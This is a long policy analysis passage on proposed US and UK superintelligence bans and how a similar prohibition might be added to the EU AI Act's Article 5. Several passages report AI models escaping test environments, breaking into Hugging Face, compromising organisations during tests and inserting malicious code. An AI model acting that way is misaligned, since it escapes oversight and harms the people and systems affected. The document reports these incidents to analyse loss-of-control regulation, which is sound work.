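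A company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. HK01 reports that other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry.

Some AI company employees have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". An engineer at Google DeepMind, Swante Scholz, also supported a ban, though not on behalf of his employer.

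In early November, the bill was still in committee in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats then won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. But unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto the bill, and the Democrats would be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

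### How the bills differ from Article 5

Most of Article 5 describes what people do with an AI system or what the system does to people, while the bills describe what a system could do. The difference is clearest for manipulation, which is on both the EU's list and the British bill's list of dangerous skills. The EU ban applies when someone supplies or uses a system that manipulates people. The British bill would apply during training, if the developer failed to take the required precautions against the system acquiring the skill. In the bill, the skill also includes honest persuasion if it leads people to do something seriously harmful, whereas the Commission treats honest persuasion as lawful.

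The bans also start to apply at different stages of a project. Article 5 does not apply during training or laboratory tests. Under Sobel's bill, a company that set out to build a superintelligence would commit an offence as soon as it started work, and any public announcement of its goal would be evidence of intent. In the United States, the pause would stop the project when it started a large training run, even if the company denied any interest in superintelligence.

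The EU's approach requires more proof of what happened but less proof of intent. To enforce the manipulation ban, an authority has to link a technique to a changed decision, and that decision to significant harm. Under the British bill, a prosecutor would not have to prove any of these, but would have to prove intention or recklessness beyond reasonable doubt. The bill makes this easier by counting work designed to improve one of the four skills as helping to develop a superintelligence, so a laboratory could be guilty without wanting to build one. It also presumes a substantial risk if the skill did improve. The prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

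The AI Act exempts research and military systems, but Sobel's bill does not. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that the work was part of research for other purposes or that they expected great benefits from it. The bill also binds the Crown, so the army could not build a superintelligence either. This might affect existing military projects, because a system that can defeat another country's air defences might well defeat Britain's. The bill's main limit is that it does not criminalise work done entirely abroad.

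Both bills go further than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let the ban end once its two conditions were met. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, and the British draft has no procedure for lifting its ban. If someone found a way to control superintelligence, legislators would have to repeal or amend the law.

### Is the target clear enough?

The definitions are an obvious weakness. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* calls superintelligence a "nebulous term", and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that even artificial intelligence has no universally accepted definition. Trump added to the confusion the day before Sanders unveiled his bill, when he said he had told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, as Common Dreams' *Sanders,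 Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. When he said in the same speech that "we will only encourage superintelligence", he may just have meant AI.

The American definition has a more serious problem than terminology, because the published summaries don't specify which humans a system has to exceed. A chatbot might beat the average person in most domains and still lose to specialists in nearly all of them. The summaries also don't specify how to divide human thinking into domains, which affects whether a system exceeds humans in most of them. Whether medicine counts as one domain or fifty could decide whether a product is legal and whether its makers face 20 years in prison.

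Supporters can fairly reply that laws often contain imprecise terms, such as "significant harm" in Article 5, which regulators and courts gradually clarify. But these bills need clearer definitions than Article 5 does, because they would send people to prison, while a mistake about significant harm usually costs a company money.

The British definition works better because it depends on whether a system could defeat the country, a question security agencies already ask about weapons and hostile states. A court could hear evidence on whether a system could disable a police network. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so the evidence would be largely expert judgement.

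### Can developers know before they train?

Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. A law that bans building a superintelligent system could therefore punish developers for a result they did not expect, or leave the authorities unable to act until the system existed.

The bills address this by covering precursors to superintelligence. Under the British bill, a prosecutor would mostly deal with questions that evaluators can already test, such as whether a model has become meaningfully better at hacking. Sobel's bill also requires rules that encourage developers to report accidental results without fear of prosecution, as long as they took the prescribed precautions. That seems wise, since a developer facing a life sentence would otherwise have a strong reason to hide a surprising test result. The American pause avoids the problem more crudely, by relying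 on training computation, which a company can estimate in advance.

This makes the bans easier to enforce but also much broader. A model that gets better at ordinary programming will usually get better at hacking too. Sobel's bill therefore requires precautions against related abilities that could transfer to the dangerous skills. Applied strictly, those precautions could hold general-purpose AI near its current level, long before anyone got close to a superintelligence. Many of the bill's supporters might welcome that, but they would then be defending a limit on most advanced AI development, which is harder to defend than a ban on superintelligence.

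### What happens to useful research?

Casar answers worries about useful AI by saying that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". That may be true of the current version, but if The Standard describes the pause correctly, a company could not modify a large model during it, perhaps not even to fix a safety fault. The bill would then need an exception for repairs.

In Britain, cybersecurity firms would be among the first to have trouble with the bill. A firm that trains a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission, is also teaching it how to break in without permission. The bill requires the burden on developers to be proportionate to the risk, and the government would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces that risk. These protections are sensible, but they apply to the precautions, not to the separate crime of pursuing automated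 AI research. A developer's best protection against that charge is to have people approve each stage of the work in advance.

Another, more general argument against a ban is that it would prevent enormous benefits. Sobel accepts that AI promises a great deal for science and medicine but says nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. If so, nobody can count on the benefits either. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in remarks quoted by Gizmodo that the best protection is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it". His plan assumes that people will be able to direct a superintelligence, which Sobel disputes.

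### Would rivals abroad simply carry on?

According to The Standard, critics warn that slower development could make the United States less competitive. A related objection, based on safety, is that if careful countries stop, a careless one may build the first superintelligence.

The sponsors of both bills agree that a national ban is not enough. Sobel's bill would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold ministerial meetings on it at least twice a year. The American bill would make it official policy to seek international agreements, supported by measures such as export controls. A country can also have reasons to ban superintelligence at home whatever its rivals do. Sobel told Parliament that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and a foreign project would not make a British one any safer.

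This is a decent reply for the United States, because a ban there would stop OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their main competitors. It is weaker for Britain, because a laboratory could leave and the bill would not apply to work it did entirely elsewhere. The main value of a British ban would then be diplomatic.

### Why the British government said no

More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter on 11 September asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. According to Stan, they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. A larger group of over 125 parliamentarians, which Sobel says he has joined, recognises superintelligence as a security threat and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a weaker demand than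 a ban.

The government's stated reason for rejecting the bill, that it is "not the right approach", is more a conclusion than a reason. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government is still "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

Ministers' answers from late 2025, before Burnham took office, suggest why they might prefer that. In November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, though the government had to take the possibility seriously, and that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In December, the minister Kanishka Narayan gave much the same assessment and said that the AI Security Institute, a government research body, had the job of building an evidence base on the risks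 (also on Parallel Parliament). Gathering evidence first is reasonable when harm builds up gradually, but Sobel's supporters fear harm that could be sudden and irreversible, in which case the decisive evidence could arrive too late.

### Three clauses for Article 5

The three clauses below, written for this reference, show how a ban might read as an eleventh item on the EU's list. No legislator or campaign group has proposed them. All three assume that legislators have also removed the exemptions for research and development.

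The use clause adapts the British bill's description of automated AI research. It would prohibit:

> the putting into service or the use of an AI system to design, train or improve AI systems, where the system determines the methods of that work and no natural person has approved each material stage in advance.

The safeguards clause follows the structure of the 2026 nudification ban, with loss of control as the forbidden outcome. It would prohibit:

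The ban would cover developing, placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system if it is reasonably foreseeable that humans will lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the system, and it lacks safeguards that reliably prevent this, whether or not such safeguards exist.

The capability clause is closest to the American bill, except that it specifies which humans count. It would prohibit:

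> the development, placing on the market, putting into service or use of an AI system that outperforms human experts in most cognitive tasks, whatever its purpose or safeguards.

Three example systems help show how the bills' definitions would apply. The first predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist and does nothing else. The second is a current frontier assistant, a chatbot that can also write code and carry out tasks online, with its provider's normal safeguards. The third is an unreleased system that a company uses to plan, run and assess AI experiments, with staff reviewing the results once a week.

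| | Protein model | Frontier assistant | Unreleased AI research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use clause | Legal | Legal, unless someone has it develop AI without approving each stage | Banned until staff approve each stage in advance |
| Safeguards clause | Legal | Probably legal, but depends on its tools and safeguards | Probably banned, unless the company can show that its safeguards are reliable |
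| Capability clause | Legal | Probably legal for now | Legal, unless it also beats experts at most other tasks |

The protein model is legal under every clause, so a ban on superintelligence need not restrict narrow scientific AI. The American pause could restrict such AI if training it took enough computation.

The assistant is harder to judge under the safeguards clause. An authority could argue that loss of control is foreseeable, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. The provider would answer that these incidents happened in testing and it can switch off a product running on its own servers. Both arguments are reasonable, so authorities might reach different decisions about similar assistants. The clause would ban too much if authorities treated every possible escape, however brief,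 as a loss of control.

Whether the capability clause bans the assistant depends heavily on the word "experts". If the clause covered any system that outperforms the average person, it might ban some of today's assistants, as the wording of the sponsors' first summary of the American bill arguably would have.

The main weakness of the capability clause is that it could miss the unreleased research system. That system could be the most dangerous of the three, since it might design a superintelligence, but it would stay legal if it was excellent at AI research and mediocre at law, medicine and most other things. The clause would apply only when the system's successor outperformed experts in most fields, which would be too late. The clause is also too broad in one respect, because it would forbid a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe.

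The use clause bans the research system but would leave a superintelligence legal if its owner used it only to design drugs. It also has a loophole, because employees could approve every stage without reading the plans. Sobel's bill deals with this for the four dangerous skills by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and the use clause would need similar wording. But the clause could also cover a small company that lets software choose the training settings for a spam filter. An exception for systems with little general capability would fix that, but legislators would then have to measure capability after all.

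The safeguards clause best fits the aim of preventing loss of control, because it applies to a dangerous system regardless of its task or test scores. However, it would give companies the least certainty, and it would permit a superintelligence with reliable safeguards, which Sanders and Casar would consider too lenient.

A drafter who wanted to stop superintelligence itself would probably do best to combine the capability clause, which would set the limit, with the use clause, which would restrict the most likely route to it. Both bills have roughly this structure, with a final target and a list of precursors. The use clause would also fit easily into Article 5, because letting an AI system build its successors without human approval is a practice, like most of what the EU already prohibits.

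## How a new prohibition is added

The EU would have to pass a new law to add a ban on superintelligence to Article 5. It has added to the list only once, when the AI Omnibus introduced the two bans on sexual images in 2026. Those bans applied within a year of the scandal that prompted them, which is fast for EU legislation, but the circumstances were unusually favourable.

### Two lists, two procedures

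The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, is easier to change than its list of prohibited practices, because the Commission can amend it by delegated act, without a new law. The Commission may add a use in one of the annex's eight areas, which include employment and law enforcement, if it can show that the risk to people's health, safety or rights is at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list. It accepts that novelty and public concern are not enough. It may also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk.

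The Act does not let the Commission amend Article 5 on its own, probably because the EU treaties let legislators delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and outlawing something is hard to describe as non-essential. Both the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers represent the national governments, must agree to any amendment. The Council normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

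The Commission could not ban superintelligence by adding it to Annex III, because the high-risk systems listed there are legal if they meet the Act's requirements. It could only impose conditions on particular uses of a superintelligence. The slower procedure would also help supporters of a ban, because once superintelligence was on the prohibited list, the Commission could not remove it without the consent of the Parliament and the Council.

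### The first annual review

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III need amending, and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. If it finds that Article 5 needs changing, it will consider proposing an amendment but does not have to propose one.

The Act sets criteria for changing Annex III but none for Article 5, so the Commission inferred its own from the reasons behind the list. In the first review, published on 20 May 2026, it set at least two conditions for a new prohibition. A new or emerging AI practice must undermine EU values or Charter rights and lie outside the current list. Other EU legislation must also leave a gap that makes a change to the list necessary.

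Superintelligence might meet the first condition, since companies are openly trying to build it, no listed prohibition covers development, and the Charter protects the right to life. The second would be harder to meet, because the Commission rejected many suggestions for new bans on the grounds that other parts of the AI Act already dealt with the problem. It could do the same here, since Chapter V requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. Supporters of a ban would have to argue that Chapter V contains no absolute limit and largely exempts work before release.

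Most governments that took part in the review saw no need to change Article 5. The majority of those at a May 2025 meeting said so, as did nine in written statements. They pointed out that the prohibitions had only just begun to apply and that nobody could enforce them until August 2026, so there was little experience to learn from.

One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems built to create or spread malware, where this could harm vital infrastructure, databases or people's fundamental rights. This comes closest to the fears about superintelligence of all the suggestions the Commission describes. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the risk, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, but it marked the issue for monitoring. The directive criminalizes intentional attacks, so it works against a criminal who uses AI to write a virus, but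 less well against what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke in without anyone telling them to.

The Commission also held a public consultation in June and July 2025, mainly about the high-risk rules. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 respondents proposed new prohibitions. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the other responses are weak evidence that people were happy with it. Companies were also the largest group, with 150 responses to civil society organisations' 56.

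The Commission looked for evidence of harm in 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news reports, and the Commission warns that such databases are neither complete nor fully verified. Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright. About another tenth mostly involved products like medical devices and self-driving cars, which the Act regulates separately. About 30% were relevant enough for closer analysis. Roughly two thirds of these, about 760 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or were serious enough for the Commission to check whether they justified a new prohibition.

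The main gap the review found concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. According to the review, the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities did not cover these systems because they do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. It concluded only that this was a potential gap to analyse further, and it postponed a fuller evaluation of Article 5 until the prohibitions had applied for at least a year. They had already applied for more than 15 months when the review appeared, but most of its evidence came from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

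The next assessment is due in 2026. A news search in early December found no second report, although this was not a thorough check.

### A harm that has not happened

The Commission put the incidents that "present hypothetical risks, without having caused any harm" into a separate category and excluded them. It analysed only cases where damage had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur.

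Relying on evidence of past harm is sensible for most of the practices on the list. If employers might misuse a new kind of sensor, for example, regulators can usually wait to see whether they do. But nobody has built superintelligence, so no database of past incidents can include a catastrophe caused by it. If the Commission insisted on evidence of that kind of harm, it could recommend a ban only when it was too late to help. The consultation had a similar problem, because the Commission took recorded incidents into account when it judged which suggestions met the threshold for a prohibition.

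Some near misses could still count despite the exclusion. If a system escaped from a test environment and engineers stopped it just before it did damage, the Commission could still judge that damage was reasonably likely. The Hugging Face incident did cause damage, so the next review could use it as evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. The Commission has also promised to monitor technological developments and emerging risks. It would still have to decide how much an incident with 2026 models reveals about far more capable ones, and it cannot decide that by counting incidents.

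### The precautionary principle

Supporters of a ban could reply that EU law does not generally make legislators wait for proof of harm. The precautionary principle allows the EU to act while scientists are still unsure whether a risk exists or how serious it is. The EU treaties prescribe this principle for environmental policy, and the EU courts also apply it to public health and safety.

A well-known example is the 2002 judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health* by what is now the EU's General Court. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because bacteria in animals might become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The court upheld the ban even though scientists had not proved that using virginiamycin in feed endangered human health, and the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. It held that legislators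 could depart from their advisers' opinion if they gave reasons and had evidence of comparable scientific quality.

But the court also held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. Legislators first need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. In the virginiamycin case, they could draw on research into how bacteria exchange resistance genes. For superintelligence, they could cite tests in which models evade oversight, the Hugging Face incident and the warnings of leading researchers. Inferring a risk of human extinction from that evidence takes many more steps, and many experts reject the inference.

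A court would probably accept that loss of control is more than conjecture, especially since the Commission already lists it among the systemic risks of the most capable models. It is less clear that a court would accept a total ban as the right response. In guidance from 2000, the Commission wrote that precautionary measures should be proportionate, reflect the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to revision as the science develops. The ban in the Statement on Superintelligence fits this guidance fairly well because it would end once two conditions were met, whereas the ban that Sanders and Casar want in the United States fits less well because it would be permanent.

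The principle is therefore a good answer to the claim that the EU is not allowed to ban a harm before it happens. It would do little to compel the Commission to act, since it mostly permits legislators to act and lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How the nudification ban passed

The EU's first new prohibitions came through the AI Omnibus, not the annual review. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and delay its high-risk rules. The Grok scandal began about a month later. In January 2026, 57 MEPs signed a letter calling for action against nudification tools, and legislators added a ban to the omnibus, which they were already considering. The Parliament adopted its position on the whole package by 569 votes to 45.

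According to the Council of the European Union, negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later. When the Commission published its review a week after that, it promised to analyse a gap that the negotiators had already agreed to close, and it still described part of the omnibus in a footnote as under negotiation.

The EU published the final regulation in July. It entered into force on 27 July, and the new bans have applied since 2 December. By comparison, the original AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force.

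In the recitals, the legislators cite Article 112(1) to show that the list should stay under review, although they amended it without waiting for the review. They justify the amendment on the grounds that nudification tools were already causing widespread harm, especially to women and children, and that this created an "urgent need for explicit regulatory prohibition".

The ban was easy to pass because the law was already open for amendment, the victims were real people, hardly anyone wanted to defend the practice, and companies with general-purpose products could comply by adding safeguards. A superintelligence ban would have none of these advantages. It would protect people from a future harm and require some of the world's richest companies to abandon a major goal. The Hugging Face incident might have had the same effect on legislators as the Grok scandal, but it happened in July, two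 months after they had agreed on the omnibus.

### Was it the wrong process?

EDRi and its partner organisations accept that the abuse is serious but object to how the EU banned it. They call Article 112 the established mechanism for adding prohibitions and accuse legislators of sidestepping it by putting the ban in the omnibus, which was supposed to contain technical simplifications. In their view, nobody properly consulted the communities the bans would affect or assessed which legal instrument would work best.

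This overstates what Article 112 can do. It produces a report, so the EU would have needed legislation in any case. If legislators had waited for the report, they would have learned that the Commission wanted to do more analysis. The ban would have come later, while people went on using these tools.

The complaint about quality is stronger. EDRi fears that the wording could lead companies to remove lawful sexual content and affect sex workers, researchers and people who provide information on sexual health. A slower process might have dealt with some of these problems. The Commission did not publish even draft guidelines until the day the bans began to apply.

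EDRi also warns that any political majority can use the same shortcut to reopen safeguards that seemed settled. Campaigners against superintelligence should take this seriously, even if they would welcome a quick amendment. If legislators add a ban to an unrelated package after a frightening incident, they could remove it in another package a few years later, once the fear has faded and companies are complaining about the cost.

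### Four ways to start

Most directly, the Commission can propose an amendment, since it is normally the only institution that can initiate EU legislation. It does not need a finding under Article 112 first. For a major proposal, it would usually publish an impact assessment setting out the evidence and explaining why milder measures would not work. The Commission can also withdraw proposals. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in October the Commission defended its withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, a separate draft law, after MEPs had asked for its revival.

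The Parliament or the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, which is within reach because its November resolution on AI got 405 votes. The Council needs a simple majority of governments. The Commission may refuse either request if it gives reasons. Before her first term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to answer the Parliament's requests with a legislative act, subject to principles such as proportionality, so refusing one would at least be embarrassing.

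Citizens can also ask the Commission to propose a prohibition through a European citizens' initiative, which needs a million signatures from EU citizens within 12 months, with a minimum number in at least seven countries. The Statement on Superintelligence had collected fewer than 100,000 signatures worldwide by late July 2026. If an initiative succeeds, the Parliament holds a hearing and the Commission must publish a reply, but it does not have to propose anything. One initiative, One of Us, collected more than 1.7 million signatures against EU funding for research that destroys human embryos. The Commission declined to act in 2014, and the Court of Justice upheld its decision in 2019. An initiative on superintelligence would be useful mainly for publicity and for showing the level of public support.

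The last route is to amend a file that is already open, as was done with the nudification ban. The AI Omnibus is now law, so supporters would need another file. EDRi mentions the Data Omnibus, a package on data rules, and the Commission proposed a Quantum Act in November, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. A superintelligence ban would look out of place in either. The Commission could also resist. If it opposes an amendment, the Council can generally adopt it only unanimously, and the Court of Justice has ruled that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose.

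A Commission proposal is the best of these routes for a ban that must survive a court challenge. Amending an open legislative file would be the fastest if a suitable file existed. The other two routes would pressure the Commission but leave the decision to it.

### Would the internal market be a sufficient legal basis?

A superintelligence ban would face the same legal limits by any route, though at different stages. The most basic question is whether the EU has the power to pass such a ban.

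Like most of the AI Act, the omnibus relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works better. In 2000, the Court of Justice struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising, largely because much of what it prohibited, such as posters and cinema advertisements, had little to do with trade between countries. A law whose real purpose was to prevent human extinction could face a similar objection.

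But the Court later upheld the EU's ban on the sale of tobacco for sucking, because differing national rules were obstructing trade. Legislators may therefore use Article 114 to protect health if they also prevent national laws from dividing the market. The EU's case for a superintelligence ban would be much stronger if several member states were about to pass their own bans.

Development is the hardest part of the ban to justify because training a model is not trade. In another tobacco case, in 2002, the Court accepted that the EU could forbid factories to make cigarettes above its tar limit even for export, since some might re-enter the EU and undermine the limit there. Legislators could similarly argue that a superintelligence would be so easy to copy, or so able to copy itself, that a ban on supply would fail without a ban on development. The analogy is reasonable, though a superintelligence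 that its owner never intends to sell is less connected to the market than a cigarette is.

If Article 114 were not enough, Article 352 allows the EU to act where the treaties set an objective but give no specific power to pursue it. Every national government and the Parliament would have to agree.

These limits affect some routes more than others. The Commission must refuse to register a citizens' initiative that asks for something manifestly outside its powers, so the organisers would be wise to ask for a ban on supply as well as development. An amendment to a proposal already under negotiation would normally have to fit that proposal's legal basis. A new Commission proposal, or a request for one from the Parliament or Council, could address the legal basis from the start.

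### National security

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so none of the four routes could produce an EU law that reliably stopped a government from building a superintelligence for its armed forces.

The EU has more power over companies. In a 2020 case about telecoms data, the Court of Justice held that governments imposing duties on private firms cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security. A ban could probably cover a commercial laboratory even if an army were one of its customers. But the AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military or security purposes, and governments would probably insist on keeping that exemption. They could do so through the Council, which must agree to any amendment.

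This would leave a serious gap, because governments have strong reasons to want superintelligence. To close it, the member states would have to bind themselves, for instance in an international treaty.

### Freedom of science and business

The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business. The EU may limit these rights by law if it respects their essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate.

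Article 3 of the Charter offers a useful precedent for restricting science, since it prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. EU law can therefore rule out one goal of research while leaving the rest of the field free. The precedent is imperfect because the Charter binds the EU and its member states rather than laboratories directly, and because cloning a person is much easier to define than building a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to defend if it clearly exempted research on weaker systems, including research on how to control them.

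In the 2026 recitals, legislators acknowledge that the nudification bans interfere with the freedom to conduct a business and with freedom of expression, but they call the interference justified because the bans are "closely tailored". They cite, for example, the exception for consent and the safeguards that keep general-purpose systems legal.

The drafter of a superintelligence ban could make the same argument for a clause that forbids systems without reliable safeguards, because a company whose safeguards worked could continue. A clause based only on capability would be harder to defend, because it would apply even to a company that had solved the safety problem.

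### Is a total ban proportionate?

EU courts assess proportionality by asking whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less restrictive one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. They usually give legislators wide discretion on complex technical questions and intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. A superintelligence ban could survive this test, but opponents would have credible arguments against it.

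They would probably start with suitability. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) notes that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. A company in Paris could say that stopping its work achieves little if the same work continues in California. The legislators could answer that a European project would add to any danger from projects elsewhere, and that the EU cannot ask other countries to stop while its own companies carry on.

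The company could also propose milder measures, such as stronger duties under Chapter V or a licence for large training runs. Supporters of a ban would have to explain why these would not be enough. Their best argument is that both measures depend on someone correctly judging that a system is safe, and a single mistake could be irreversible. This argument is weaker against a licence that required convincing proof of safety, but such a licence would be close to a ban anyway. A ban that legislators had to review every few years, or that ended when its conditions were met, would be easier to justify than a permanent one.

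The possible harm is so great that even a low probability of it could justify a heavy burden. The size of that burden is also uncertain, because a superintelligence might cure diseases as well as make money. A careful impact assessment would help with all three questions, which is another reason to prefer a Commission proposal to a last-minute amendment by legislators, even though an amendment might pass sooner.

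### Slow down the frontier, simplify the rules

The Commission has recently shown more concern about advanced AI but no interest in a ban. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said that the dangers of self-improving models were becoming clearer. She mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She also said that the chief executives of leading AI companies had told the EU it was time to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her as saying.

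Von der Leyen's pledge was much more modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's initiatives, promises to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and to work more with partner countries on model evaluation and early warning. Under this plan, the companies would decide how much to slow down and the EU would help them. Von der Leyen called the AI Act crucial but did not announce any change to it.

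Von der Leyen also said that Europe does not need to develop frontier AI itself to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a major shift from 2025. This shift could make a ban easier to accept, because the EU would be giving up something it no longer considers essential. But she also wants European industry to use AI far more, and companies might worry that a ban would deprive them of the best models.

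Pressure to simplify EU rules makes it harder to add a new prohibition. The Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year, according to *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026). The AI Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension. On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special representative for industrial AI, listed simpler rules among four ways to speed up progress. The Commission will review progress on his recommendations in March 2027.

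Still, the omnibus shows that a ban can pass during a deregulation campaign. A narrow superintelligence ban would also create little paperwork for the hospitals, farms and factories that the Commission wants to help, since very few companies could build such a system. The ban would be harder to pass if it relied on a low computation threshold or covered ordinary automation of AI research, because it would affect many more businesses.

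The Parliament is divided too. In a debate on 22 October, several MEPs compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons, and there was broad support for international cooperation, including with the United States and China. MEPs disagreed about how far governments should regulate AI and how much responsibility its developers should bear. Michael McNamara, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, argued for talks with China. An MEP can compare AI to nuclear weapons and support international cooperation, including talks with China, without wanting to change Article 5.

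For now, the EU seems more interested in an international agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, cites a Politico report that Virkkunen will keep seeking an agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU has also backed a plan by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. A national or EU ban could be part of such an agreement, but the EU might treat the negotiations as a reason to wait.

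The heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that they heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. They cannot amend the Act themselves, but if they asked for a ban, the Commission would find their request much harder to ignore than a petition.

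## Enforcement and effect outside the EU

A superintelligence ban in Article 5 would be subject to the same enforcement rules as the other ten items. Legislators designed those rules for companies that sell AI in Europe and want to keep selling it. A company building a superintelligence might have nothing to sell yet, and would probably be based outside Europe.

### Who enforces the list

National authorities chosen by each government enforce most of Article 5. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it would probably be responsible for a superintelligence that its developer sold directly, but not for products that other companies built on that superintelligence.

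These bodies received their powers in stages. The rules on fines took effect in August 2025, six months after the first prohibitions. Governments also had to appoint their authorities by then, though many missed the deadline. The powers to investigate AI systems and order them off the market have applied only since August 2026. An authority can now order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an illegal system within at most 15 working days.

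According to The Brussels Times (2026), the Commission says that individuals and organisations can enforce the rules directly in court instead of relying on the authorities, and that there is a special complaint tool for systems under the AI Office.

There still seems to be no decision under Article 5. The Brussels Times mentions none in its report on the Commission's statement of 2 December. The main enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to call the prohibitions ineffective, and some companies may have dropped a product to comply without announcing it. But there is still no known case in which Article 5 forced a large AI developer to change its plans.

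### Acting under another law

On 2 December, the day the nudification bans began to apply, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission asked whether the companies had assessed the risks, including the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

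A request for information is an early step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. It also concerns the platforms where people find undressing apps, which the Digital Services Act covers, while Article 5 of the AI Act is mainly aimed at the apps' suppliers. Using both laws makes sense because an app's maker may be anonymous or far away, whereas Apple and Google are easy to find and have a lot to lose.

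Removing apps from app stores would do little against superintelligence, because a company can keep its best system in-house to do research. The measure has more effect on undressing apps, which lose many of their users when they disappear from the stores.

### 7% of turnover

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can set a lower fine and must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional.

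A maximum fine of 7% of revenue is a lot of money, but it is small compared with a frontier developer's value and planned spending. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's annualised revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of the year, and 7% of that is $1.4 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $500 billion a month earlier, so the fine would have been less than 0.3% of the company's value. Altman also put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, so the fine would have equalled about three days of that spending. OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, and the maximum fine with it, but so has the company's value.

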